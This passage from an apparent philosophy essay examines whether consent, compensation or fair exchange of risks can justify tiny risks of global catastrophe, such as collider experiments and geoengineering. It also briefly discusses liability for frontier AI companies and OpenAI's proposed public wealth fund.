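A particle collider does not fit the second or third justification well. It averts no greater danger, except in the remote sense that basic physics might someday save lives, whereas the scientists at Trinity could at least point to a war. If a collider destroyed the Earth, no society would be left to help the victims. That leaves consent, which brings back the problem that any one person could veto a risk to everyone. Steigleder says little about such catastrophes, but he prefers too much prevention to too little, unless the preventive measures could themselves cause a catastrophe.

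Someone could accept that any one person may veto an experiment that might end the world. Unlike a veto over driving, which would make ordinary life impossible, this veto would affect very few activities. This answer is better than it may look, but it gives the decision to whoever is most frightened or stubborn, however bad their reasons. It also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a project might prevent a catastrophe, vetoing it exposes everyone else to that risk without their consent.

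### Hansson's objections to collective consent

Some writers on engineering and business ethics have tried to extend informed consent from patients to whole communities. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson argues that these attempts fail because companies and planners deal with people collectively, not one at a time as a doctor does.

His first argument is that nobody can say precisely whose consent to seek. A surgeon knows which patient to ask, but a company planning a factory may not know who will breathe its smoke. This problem is smaller when the danger is global. If an experiment could destroy the Earth, everyone alive is affected, and the only dispute is over whether to count people not yet born.

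Hansson then discusses the veto that informed consent gives each patient. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing others from having it. If one resident refuses a power station, either nobody gets it or she lives beside it against her will. Hansson thinks it unrealistic to give a veto to everyone an engineering project affects, but a procedure without one doesn't do for residents what informed consent does for patients. A company that held a vote and overruled the minority could not truthfully say that the minority had consented.

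He gives most weight to a third argument, that informed consent invites people to accept or reject a proposal somebody else has already made. He wants the public to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. Defenders of informed consent could reply that a good doctor explains the alternatives too. But the doctor usually chooses which ones to mention, and in technology the alternatives may matter more than the final yes or no. People consulted about RHIC might have asked Brookhaven to wait for a better safety review rather than cancel the collider.

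Hansson accepts that informed consent can have a role between a company and individuals, such as its customers and employees. A worker can turn down a dangerous task without stopping everyone else from working. But if she agrees to do it, her agreement may not be enough to justify the risk. Steigleder points out that a surgeon can rely on the agreement of a patient who would otherwise die, because the surgeon did not create the emergency. An employer can't rely in the same way on the agreement of a worker who accepts avoidable exposure to chemicals for fear of losing her income, because the employer could make the job safer.

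The philosopher Jukka Varelius answers Hansson's point about the veto in *Collective Informed Consent and Decision Power* (2009). He argues that a veto is sometimes appropriate in collective decisions, and that where it is not, each person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. He thinks even ownership does not always bring a veto, because it would be wrong to let an owner block the use of land that means nothing to her if other people needed it to survive. Collective informed consent would then involve comparing the importance of different people's interests.

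When everyone's life is at stake, Varelius's rule would come close to giving everyone in the world an equal vote. A farmer in Peru has as much to lose as a physicist at Brookhaven, so under the rule she should have about as much say. The physicist may gain more from the experiment, but a career matters little compared with a life. An equal vote is much more than any laboratory has offered. It would still give no one a veto, which weakens the comparison with medicine, where a patient can refuse even if a majority disagrees.

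### Consent to changing the climate

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. It would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, an influential set of rules for governing geoengineering, researchers should inform and consult the people their work affects, and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those people. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, asks what consent to geoengineering could mean and compares three kinds.

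Explicit consent would give a decision the clearest authority, because people would have agreed to it. But researchers could not ask everyone or expect everyone to say yes. They would also struggle to explain effects they did not understand themselves. It is hard to call an agreement voluntary when those who refuse must live under the altered climate anyway. Steigleder's comparison of the surgeon and the employer applies here too. A country threatened by rising seas that agreed to geoengineering by the states whose emissions had caused the problem would be more like the employer's worker than the surgeon's patient.

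Tacit consent avoids the practical difficulty by treating silence as agreement. Committees often work this way, with the chair asking for objections and hearing none. That can be fair when everyone in the room understands the proposal and feels able to speak. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, calls the general idea "too capacious", because it can suggest that people consent to everything they don't resist. People may be silent because they haven't noticed, don't understand or are afraid. The public raised no objection to the Trinity test because it did not know about the test.

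Under what Wong calls implied consent, officials infer that people would accept risks similar to those they already accept. This at least uses evidence about how people behave. But it requires an objective way to judge whether two technologies are equally risky, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. People may also apply different values to a purchase than to a change in the climate, and their values may shift over time. Wong warns that the method gives the decision to the experts who judge which risks are similar, with little role for the public.

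On O'Neill's account, people consent to an action under a description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to its consequences or to other descriptions of it. A patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive the bad news it brings. Similarly, a woman who drives to visit her sister agrees to the trip and perhaps to its dangers, but not to a one-in-a-million chance of death from any source a laboratory might choose.

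Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to apply, because officials only have to work out what people would accept under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin and others have doubted that an agreement nobody made can give a decision legitimacy. If the legitimacy comes from the fairness of the conditions, one could appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out. Wong also doubts that everyone could accept the same conditions, because geoengineering raises questions about the good life and the good society, on which people reasonably disagree.

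Representatives could also consent on people's behalf. David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a norm for geoengineering research in 2009, but by 2013 they had given it up and looked instead to decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Representatives can hire experts, demand alternatives and refuse for the people they represent. But individuals can then no longer refuse for themselves, and no existing body represents everyone a global risk would affect. A smaller community may still be able to refuse as a group. Kyle Whyte argues that when early geoengineering research could give outsiders a large degree of control over Indigenous peoples' basic needs, those peoples should first consent through their own laws and ways of making decisions.

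Wong does not recommend any one of these models. He argues that people choose a model of consent partly because of the political order they favour, so those who believe in participatory democracy tend to assume that consent must be explicit. This explains why people in this debate talk past one another, but it doesn't make the models equally good. If consent can be inferred from silence, or from what people would have said, the person imposing the risk gets to decide whether others have consented.

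### Being told, being heard and being able to object

The objections count heavily against giving everyone a veto, but much less against requiring institutions to meet the other duties a doctor has to a patient. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, recommends a more extensive procedure for technology than for medicine, but one that gives each individual less power to decide the outcome. She reasons that patients seldom question the aim of medicine, whereas people often dispute the point of a technology. For example, opponents of antennas for third-generation mobile phones complained that the antennas served only luxury. A consultation limited to the size of the health risk would have missed their main objection.

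Being told about a risk means learning of it before anyone decides to take it, in terms a layperson can follow. This does not require everyone to agree, so it does not paralyse decisions, but the Trinity nuclear test failed to meet even this requirement. Wartime secrecy explains the failure, but a government that hides a risk also prevents the people exposed to it from pointing out mistakes. O'Neill warns that more information can make things worse, because few people have the time or ability to absorb it all. Publishing a long technical report may therefore formally meet the requirement without informing most people.

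Being heard gives people a chance to influence the decision while it is still open, including whether the project is worth doing and what else might achieve the same purpose. This answers Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals. But decision-makers can listen and still carry on, so people also need to be able to take objections to somebody who can delay or stop the project and must answer their reasons. Unlike a veto, an objection can fail. Its success depends on the reasons given rather than the number of objectors, so one person with a good argument might stop an experiment even if the mere dislike of a million people might not.

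## The view that compensation can replace consent

Most people think a driver who scrapes a parked car can settle the matter by paying for the repair, even though the owner never consented. Perhaps a laboratory that cannot ask 8 billion people for consent could pay them instead. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who believed in strong natural rights, examines the idea that compensation can replace consent in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures a line around each person that others may not cross without her consent, and asks why people shouldn't be free to cross it as long as they pay full compensation. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than if they had not crossed.

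### Why Nozick limits the proposal

One of Nozick's objections is that requiring only full compensation lets the person who imposes a harm keep all the gains from the exchange. Suppose a factory owner would pay up to $1,000 to dump waste on a field, and the farmer would accept as little as $100. If they bargain, the price could end up anywhere in between. If the owner may dump first and then pay full compensation, he always pays $100. Nozick calls the price they would have agreed on "market compensation", but the only reliable way to discover it is to let them bargain.

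Nozick also thinks that payment does not remove fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour received $2,000 for a broken arm may think him lucky. But if a stranger told her that he might break her arm next month and would pay her $2,000 if he did, she would spend the month afraid. If the law allowed such attacks whenever the victim was paid, many people who were never attacked would also live in fear, and nobody would compensate them for it. Nozick concludes that society may ban acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. Taking someone's car for a month and paying for it is different, because few people would fear it.

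Nozick has other reasons for caution. Some injuries may be beyond compensation, the person who causes an injury may not have the money, and the whole system treats people as means to others' ends. So he would allow acting first and paying later only when nobody dreads the act and when finding the victims or negotiating with them is impossible or extremely expensive. Even then the benefits must be great enough, and he admits he has no precise rule for deciding when they are. The argument is part of his attempt to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, thinks this attempt fails at every step.

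A collider meets the condition about cost, since negotiating with everyone alive would be far too expensive. It may also meet the condition about fear, because Nozick notes that people can stop fearing a dreadful outcome if its probability is low enough. But fear is a poor guide here because, as Steigleder points out, people often don't know that they face a risk. The army kept the Trinity test secret, so people living nearby did not fear it, but their lack of fear does little to justify the test.

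### Paying for the harm or paying for the risk

Nozick describes three ways to treat a risky act. Society can ban it, allow it if the person responsible pays those it harms, or allow it if that person pays everyone it puts at risk. Paying only the victims is much cheaper, and courts normally work this way. Governments have also paid some of the people harmed by nuclear tests.

Death is the hard case for compensation because the victim can't spend the money. Nozick suggests that the payment could go to her estate and that she could sell the right to it while alive. If a laboratory promised $10 million for each death it caused and her chance of dying was 2 in 100 million, a company might pay her up to 20 cents for that right. She would then be compensated for the risk itself, and the company would collect the $10 million if she died.

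Nobody can be compensated after an accident that kills everybody. No company would be left to pay, and there would be no heirs to receive the money, no laboratory to sue and no court to hear the case. An institution that might cause human extinction can therefore compensate people only in advance, for the risk.

### Twenty cents each

Economists put a price on small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 such workers receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. Sunstein reports in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that the US Environmental Protection Agency at one time used about $6.1 million, a figure drawn mostly from studies of actual risks at work and in consumer goods.

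Take $10 million as a round number and apply it to the main limit that Dar's group set for RHIC, a chance of 2 in 100 million over ten years:

0.00000002 × $10,000,000 = $0.20 per person.

0.20 × 8,000,000,000 = $1.6 billion for everyone alive.

The second figure equals 160 expected deaths at $10 million each, so the institution pays for the total while each person receives compensation for her own small share. This appeals to anyone who thinks both numbers matter.

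At $10 million per statistical life, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $100,000 a person, and for a 2% risk, $200,000. But few people would accept a 2% risk of death for $200,000, and some would refuse any sum. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) cites 1980 work by Ronald Howard showing that the value of a statistical life is constant only for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

A simple model shows why. Let *w* be a person's wealth, *p* the risk, *c* the payment and *u* how good her life is at a given level of wealth, with death counted as zero. The payment leaves her no worse off if

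(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* + *c*) = *u*(*w*).

Suppose she has $100,000, and each doubling of her wealth improves her life by the same amount, so that *u* is 100 plus the natural logarithm of her wealth divided by $100,000. The 100 makes her price for a very small risk match a statistical life of $10 million. Solving for the payment gives

*c* = $100,000 × (e<sup>100*p*/(1 − *p*)</sup> − 1).

| Risk of death | Payment at the flat rate | Payment she would need |
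|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 million | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | about $10,500 |
| 1% | $100,000 | about $175,000 |
| 2% | $200,000 | about $670,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | about $19 million |

Money does less for a person the more of it she has, and it does nothing if she dies. Other assumptions would change the numbers. If there is a limit to how much money can improve a life, no payment is enough above some level of risk. Even at the flat rate, compensating everyone alive for a 2% risk would take $1.6 quadrillion, more than a decade of the world's economic output.

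The flat rate may be too low for even a tiny risk of extinction. A miner who takes a dangerous job knows that if he dies, his family can live on what he earned, but in a global catastrophe the family dies too. Barrett (2017), in *Value of Global Catastrophic Risk Information*, warns that a typical value of a statistical life may be inappropriate for such events.

### Posner's price for the human race

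Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, did a calculation like this for RHIC in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Parson, who reviewed the book, Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000, which put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He took the chance of a strangelet disaster to be 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years once later losses are discounted. He estimated that the collider would be worth $400 million more than it cost if there were no such risk, so including the risk turned that gain into a net loss of $100 million.

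Posner accepted the usual values of a few million dollars per life, but cut them about a hundredfold, to $50,000, for chances of death below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such risks. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons "remotely persuasive". Posner valued the loss from an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, because such an impact is likely enough to get the higher value per life. An asteroid that kills everyone is rarer and gets the lower value, so the loss, oddly, comes to only $600 trillion, a fifth as much.

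Parson objects more broadly that anyone can reverse the result by making defensible changes to the inputs. With the CERN team's upper limit on the risk, its cost falls from $500 million to $10 million. With an ordinary value of life, the cost is 40 to 100 times higher than Posner estimated. Lowering the collider's benefits from $250 million a year to $200 million would be enough to reject the project even if the risk were ignored. Parson thinks the disagreement about the collider is really about how much danger a society should accept in the pursuit of knowledge, and that Posner's calculations help to frame this question but not to answer it.

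Other critics object to putting any price on extinction. An article from the libertarian Mises Institute calls Posner's $600 trillion figure "perhaps the greatest unintentional reductio ad absurdum" of his school of legal thought. But without a price, it is hard to limit how much should be spent to avert a tiny risk. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of extreme climate change could overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. According to Econlib, William Nordhaus replied that, by Weitzman's reasoning, the world would spend $10 trillion to avert a one-in-100-billion danger. At Posner's price, averting a one-in-100-billion chance of extinction would be worth $6,000.

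Posner's calculation also doesn't require anyone to be compensated. It compares total gains with total losses, so the gains could exceed the losses even if all the gains went to physicists and all the losses to farmers in Peru. In Nozick's example of airport noise, by contrast, airlines should fly only if their passengers gain enough to cover the neighbours' losses, and the airlines or passengers should then compensate the neighbours.

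### Who would get the money

Paying 20 cents to everyone alive at the time would have cost $1.2 billion, three times the net benefit that Posner initially credited to RHIC. The US Department of Energy owns the collider, so American taxpayers would have funded the payments, including those to themselves. The expense might have been a good reason not to build it. But the physicists at Brookhaven thought the true probability of a catastrophe was zero, and on that estimate they owed nothing. The amount owed depends on the probability, so an institution that must pay has an interest in finding a low one.

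Delivering the money would be another problem. Nozick uses the same sum when discussing pollution, pointing out that nobody would sue over a 20-cent cost even if it fell on every American. He suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the public and keep whatever people fail to claim. No court has the authority to hear such a case for the whole world, and sending 20 cents to a village without banks would probably cost more than that. A laboratory could pay governments instead, but some would not pass the money on, and no payment could reach people who have not been born.

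These are practical difficulties, and a world with better institutions might solve most of them. A deeper problem is that some people would not accept any sum for even a tiny chance that their children will die, so nothing would fully compensate them. If the laboratory must satisfy them too, it can't proceed, and every individual has a veto again. If a regulator declares that 20 cents is enough for everybody, the laboratory can proceed, but it has paid a tax on risk rather than bought anything from the people who would have refused. Such a tax could still be useful because it makes an institution count dangers it would otherwise ignore, but it doesn't replace consent.

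Setting the right price for each person would also be awkward. Poor people generally accept less money for the same risk, so a laboratory that paid people what they would accept would pay a Peruvian farmer less than a Swiss banker for the same chance of death. Paying everyone equally seems fairer, but then the payments would no longer match what each person would have accepted.

### Liability for AI disasters

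Companies that build frontier AI may already have to pay for harm they cause, because courts can hold them liable for negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that even voluntary safety standards can matter in American courts, which may find a company negligent for falling short of reasonable practice when the whole industry does too. In 1932, for example, a court held a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one.

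A catastrophe could exceed any industry's ability to compensate. Nuclear power has the same problem. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry owes after a radiation accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims can get some money quickly, but the cap does not reduce the damage. The European Union considered a directive on AI liability and abandoned it in early 2025.

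Liability pays people for harm they have suffered, so it offers nothing to someone who faces a risk but is not harmed. Insurance prices the risk in advance, but the premium goes to the insurer. Liability is better defended as a way to make companies careful, which is mainly how Kierans and colleagues use it in their proposals on documenting safety measures. That incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. After a smaller accident, a court could try to charge the company for the larger one it had risked. Those damages would come closer to payment for risk, but probably only the victims of the smaller accident would receive them.

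### OpenAI's wealth fund

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the plan as covering "every citizen", including people with no money in financial markets. According to corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, the government would manage the fund, AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses. The Decoder describes it as a way to send the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens.

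Because the fund would share profits, its payments would grow with the success of its investments rather than with the danger, as compensation for risk would. If AI became more dangerous and less profitable, people would receive less money for a larger risk. The proposal covers only American citizens, although the risk falls on everyone. Nobody could avoid the risk by refusing the money, and in the worst case there would be no money. At the flat rate of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk, compensating 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

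OpenAI didn't present the fund as compensation for a risk of death, so it would be unfair to judge it only by that standard. The fund addresses Nozick's other worry, that someone who imposes a cost and pays only enough to cover it keeps all the gains. Sharing ownership of AI companies would spread those gains, at least within one country. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes the proposal as one response to public anxiety about lost jobs and concentrated wealth. In the same report, Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, says that AI companies can no longer oppose all regulation and are trying to put themselves "in the driver's seat" instead. A larger dividend would not resolve her complaint, which is about who makes the decisions.

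## Fair exchange of risks

Drivers do not pay the pedestrians they endanger, and few people think they should. The pedestrian probably drives or takes the bus too, and she eats food that arrived by lorry. She benefits from the same arrangement that puts her at risk, so nobody has to work out what to pay her. Hansson, a philosopher who doubts that whole communities can give informed consent, bases a theory of acceptable risk on such exchanges.

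### Why people may drive

Hansson starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right that others not expose her to a risk of harm to her health or property. This sounds impossible to live by, but a prima facie right can be overridden, and Hansson calls the question of what can override it the exemption problem. He does not think a low probability is enough. Nozick had noticed that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no principled way to say which harms are too small to count. Hansson thinks the same tradition also has no principled way to say which chances of harm are too small to count.

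Hansson reaches his own answer by proposing rules and revising them. If people could impose a risk whenever somebody's gain outweighed it, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers far away. If each exposed person had to gain more than she risked, any one person could stop the traffic, because strangers' car journeys don't benefit her and slightly raise her chance of dying. So he considers a permission that everyone shares. If others may drive near her and she may drive near them, she can gain more than she risks overall, even though each of their trips taken alone is bad for her.

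People also exchange risks of different kinds. Hansson imagines a woman who lives beside a factory and never uses its product, but uses the product of a distant factory, while someone living beside that distant factory buys what the nearby one makes. Each bears a risk for the other's benefit, and in a real economy the chains of exchange are much longer. Hansson therefore considers allowing any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

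That still permits too much. A society might protect its upper class and give the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Everyone would benefit, but nearly all the gains would go to the protected class. Hansson's final rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage and gives her a fair share of the benefits. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities that come from disease and disability. Traffic fumes, for instance, do more harm to someone with asthma than to her neighbours.

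Hansson (2013) discusses equal influence alongside justice in *The Ethics of Risk*. Someone who gets her share of the benefits but has no say over the risks could still have a complaint.

### Stricter than adding up totals

Professional risk analysts usually compare total benefits with total risks, as Posner did for the collider. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic value to the whole population may outweigh the damage to health, but the people next door suffer all the damage and get little of the money. Under his rule, the neighbours themselves must benefit overall. An analyst who wants to impose a risk on Ms Smith normally has to show that the risk is acceptable. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) argues that the analyst should instead have to justify exposing Ms Smith in particular.

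He also points out an odd contrast between risk analysis and mainstream economics. Mainstream economics doesn't endorse taking money from a rich person to give to a poor one unless the rich person agrees, but risk analysis lets the rich person expose the poor one to danger against her will if he gains enough from it.

Treating people separately can lead to more expected deaths. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the managers send in the only competent repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so anyone who minimizes expected deaths must send him in. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairman. He doesn't claim that releasing the gas is the only right choice, and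 many people would not accept ten expected deaths for the sake of that fairness.

The best argument for totals is that chance averages out over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will survive each year. Hansson points out that this argument fails for unique or very rare events, and that no amount of averaging could make up for a nuclear war. It also fails for an experiment that might destroy the Earth, because if it did, there would be no later decisions to average over.

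### Judging the decision from afterwards

Hansson proposes a method called hypothetical retrospection for making particular decisions, which his rule doesn't settle. The decision-maker imagines how the future might go after each option, then judges from each of those futures whether the choice was acceptable, given what she knew and valued when she made it.

This is different from trying to avoid regret. Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms but still see that she chose sensibly. An owner who buys a fire alarm for a building that never catches fire can defend the expense because a fire was possible when he bought it.

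For each option, Hansson recommends looking for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. If one option is acceptable in every future, the decision-maker should choose an option of that kind. Otherwise she should choose the one whose worst case is least indefensible. Let *f*(*a*, *v*) be how badly option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from future viewpoint *v*. She then picks the option with the lowest value of

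max<sub>*v*</sub> *f*(*a*, *v*).

Because *f* already includes the probabilities known at the time, the worst imaginable outcome does not always decide the matter. An option can be defensible even in a future where it has led to a very unlikely disaster.

Hansson's motive for the method is how people talk after accidents. Companies seldom say an accident was an acceptable result of maximizing total benefit. They say they should have done more to prevent it, or they blame someone else. A justification that nobody would give to accident investigators is a poor reason for imposing the risk in the first place.

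For futures where the decision-maker can no longer reason, such as one where the world has ended and nobody is left to investigate, Hansson allows an imagined evaluator with her moral standards to judge the decision in her place. At Brookhaven, such an evaluator would accept the strong theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist as a point in the laboratory's favour. But in the future where the Earth was destroyed, it would be hard to defend the laboratory's apparent failure to seek a new authorization after Busza's group withdrew its reassurance. Waiting for a better review would have been much easier to defend, since in the likely future where the collider was safe, the only loss would have been a delay.

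The method has weaknesses. Evaluators with different values will reach different verdicts, and Hansson calls it a framework for moral argument that does not replace a moral theory. Imagining the dead planet vividly may also make any probability seem too high. Finally, Hansson expects distant futures to drop out of the comparison because the effects of a choice usually become less certain with time. The effects of extinction, however, would be permanent.

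### Who is exposed, who gains and who decides

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) gives analysts a three-step procedure to use alongside an ordinary risk assessment. Analysts first identify who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who makes the decisions, noting that one person can have several of these roles. They then classify the roles in more detail and look for ethically troubling combinations, such as a decision-maker who profits from other people's exposure. Finally, they weigh the risks and benefits for each individual and examine how these are distributed, whose rights are at stake and who holds power. They also consider people with smaller roles, such as experts and journalists.

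Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, list seven questions from Hansson's earlier work with Hermansson. Three concern benefits: whether the people at risk gain anything, whether the distribution is fair, and whether compensation or redistribution could make it less unfair. Three concern control: how far the people at risk decide on the risk themselves, whether they have the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot be informed or included at all. The last is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure.

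Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand apply these questions to small reactors that a company builds in one country and ships to another. Indonesia, which has never had a commercial nuclear power station, is considering a molten-salt design that they say nobody has attempted before. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards require activities with radiation risks to yield "an overall benefit". Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand would require a benefit, in money or in kind, for the people who live near the reactor and bear the risk.

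A global risk exposes everybody, including the decision-makers, whereas a factory director can live upwind of the smoke. The Brookhaven physicists would have died with everyone else if their collider had caused a global catastrophe, which is some evidence that they sincerely thought it was safe. But they also stood to gain more than almost anyone, so a risk that was worth taking for them might not have been worth taking for others. Some lawyers judge a precaution by whether an average person would take it if she bore all its costs and received all its benefits. Hansson thinks this test is too lax, because a more cautious person shouldn't have to accept a risk merely because most people would.

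### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also thinks that a policy has to be justifiable to each person separately. On his theory, a form of contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. This depends on how the strongest objection any individual has to the principle compares with the strongest objection any individual has to the alternatives, so small objections from many people do not add up to a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician in a television station is receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses much.

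Hansson is sceptical of older contract theories, in which imaginary people choose a society's rules without knowing what place they will have in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that John Rawls expected them to choose the society where the worst position is better than in any other, while John Harsanyi expected them to choose the one with the highest average prospects. Scanlon avoids this dispute because his test concerns people's reasons for objecting, not choices made behind a veil of ignorance.

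Risk also raises the question for Scanlon of whether to judge people's objections ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, a person's objection weakens as the harm to her becomes less likely. Ex post, the objection is as strong as the harm to whoever eventually suffers it, even if nobody can yet say who that will be. Scanlon originally reasoned ex post. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view.

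A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery, and in the remaining case it doesn't work and the child dies. Many parents would choose the second for their own child, because a 0.1% risk of death seems better than a certain limp. Each child then has better prospects with the second vaccine, so ex ante nobody can reasonably reject it. But if the risks are independent, the expected number of deaths is

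1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,

and it is practically certain that some children will die. Ex post, the complaint of a child who dies is much stronger than the complaint of a child who limps, so the first vaccine is the right one.

Both views face objections. If a blood test identified the thousand children in advance, they would face certain death from the second vaccine, and the ex ante view would then favor the first. It seems odd that learning the victims' names should matter so much when the number of deaths stays the same. The ex post view seems to forbid most car journeys, because driving is certain to kill someone and most journeys only save the driver some inconvenience.

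*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that it brings back the adding up of different people's interests. Scanlon's technician shows how this could happen. Suppose ten million viewers each have an equal chance of being the technician. Before anyone knows who it will be, each might prefer an uninterrupted match to avoiding a 1 in 10 million chance of painful shocks. If so, everyone would accept a policy of leaving the technician where he is. Frick responds to such cases that each stage of a policy must be justifiable with the information available at that stage. Once the accident has happened, the station knows who is suffering and can't justify leaving him there.

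*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises the further difficulty that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices are owed compensation. Someone hit by a bus may have had good prospects from living in a city with buses, but those prospects do little for her once she is injured.

### A physicist, a taxpayer and a farmer

Suppose that the LHC had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. A physicist who works there would easily pass Hansson's test. She gets years of rewarding work, knows the arguments about safety, and can influence the experiment. Her case is troubling because she benefits from a risk to everyone else and may also be one of the experts who assess it.

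A taxpayer in one of CERN's member states pays a few francs a year towards it. In return she gets some scientific knowledge, and perhaps work if her employer supplies the laboratory. Her government has a vote in CERN's council, so she has a little influence over the decision. Whether she benefits overall depends on how much she cares about physics, but she lives in a rich country that spreads the benefits of science fairly widely. Hansson's rule would probably allow CERN to expose her to the risk.

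A farmer in a country outside CERN has the same chance of dying but no vote, and nobody has told her about the experiment. Her government imposes no comparable risk on the physicists, so she isn't exchanging one danger for another as drivers do. Considered alone, the collider doesn't benefit her, so Hansson's rule forbids exposing her to the risk. Compensating her might change that. At $10 million per statistical life, a one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent, so a well or a vaccination programme for her village would be more than enough. She would then benefit overall, but she would still have no influence over the decision.

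Ex ante contractualism favours the laboratory more. The farmer objects to about as much danger as a driver accepts in a few hundred metres, whereas the physicist would lose the main project of her career if CERN cancelled the experiment. The taxpayer has only a weak objection either way. The physicist's objection prevails because the farmer's gains no strength from the billions of people who share it, and the eight expected deaths play no part in the comparison. At a 1% risk, the farmer's objection would easily outweigh the physicist's, so the ex ante view does limit risk. The limit depends on how much the person with the most to gain from the experiment would lose if it were cancelled.

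The ex ante and ex post views differed on the vaccines because each child had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, but it was almost certain that some child would die. With the collider, the farmer's chance of dying and the chance that anyone dies are both one in a billion. If ex post contractualists discount a complaint by the chance that anyone suffers the harm, they agree with the ex ante view about the collider. If they don't discount it, the farmer's complaint has the full weight of a death, and the laboratory can't proceed, however small the risk. Both results would be the same if she were one of ten people instead of one of 8 billion.

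A third version, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discounts complaints by objective risk, the chance that really exists in the world, however uncertain people are about it. The farmer never had a complaint if the laws of nature rule out dangerous strangelets; otherwise, her complaint is strong in proportion to the real chance of making one. This is hard to use as a guide, because the laboratory would have to settle the disputed physics before it knew whether it owed her anything.

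The farmer may do better to object to the general principle than to the one experiment. If any institution could impose a one-in-a-billion risk whenever its own experts considered it worthwhile, the risks would accumulate, and no outsider would check the total or the experts' figures. She could propose instead that laboratories need an outside review first. The physicist would have a much weaker objection to the resulting delay than to losing the experiment.

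### What counts as one system

Whether the farmer benefits under Hansson's rule depends mainly on how broadly the system of risks is defined. She gets nothing from the LHC alone, but she may have gained a great deal from modern science as a whole, through vaccines, fertilizer and weather forecasts, and CERN could claim that its collider is part of that system. The World Wide Web, which began at CERN, might also count as a benefit. But CERN had the Web almost twenty years before it started the LHC, so the farmer could have had the Web without the collider.

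If the system is defined very broadly, almost any risk can be justified. The farmer would only have to be better off than she would be without modern technology, so the benefits of antibiotics could justify exposing her to any single danger. Defining the system very narrowly would rule out almost every risk, because each factory considered alone is bad for somebody nearby, and Hansson would be back with the rule that let anyone stop the traffic.

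His point about driving suggests a way to draw the boundary. If others were forbidden to drive near a person, then realistically she would be forbidden to drive near them too, so the risks and benefits of driving come together. On this reading, two activities belong to one system if society couldn't realistically forbid one and keep the other. A world without the LHC could still have vaccines, so the benefits of vaccines can't justify the collider to the farmer. A physicist might answer that no realistic rule would stop the LHC alone, and that a society which forbade experiments over such remote dangers would also lose research that helps farmers. That answer would need evidence about how research policy works.

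It is also unclear what counts as a fair distribution. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that the answer depends on the moral theory one chooses. They favour judging fairness by what people are able to do and be, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen. On that measure the farmer's poverty is a serious injustice, but a one-in-a-billion risk adds almost nothing to it.

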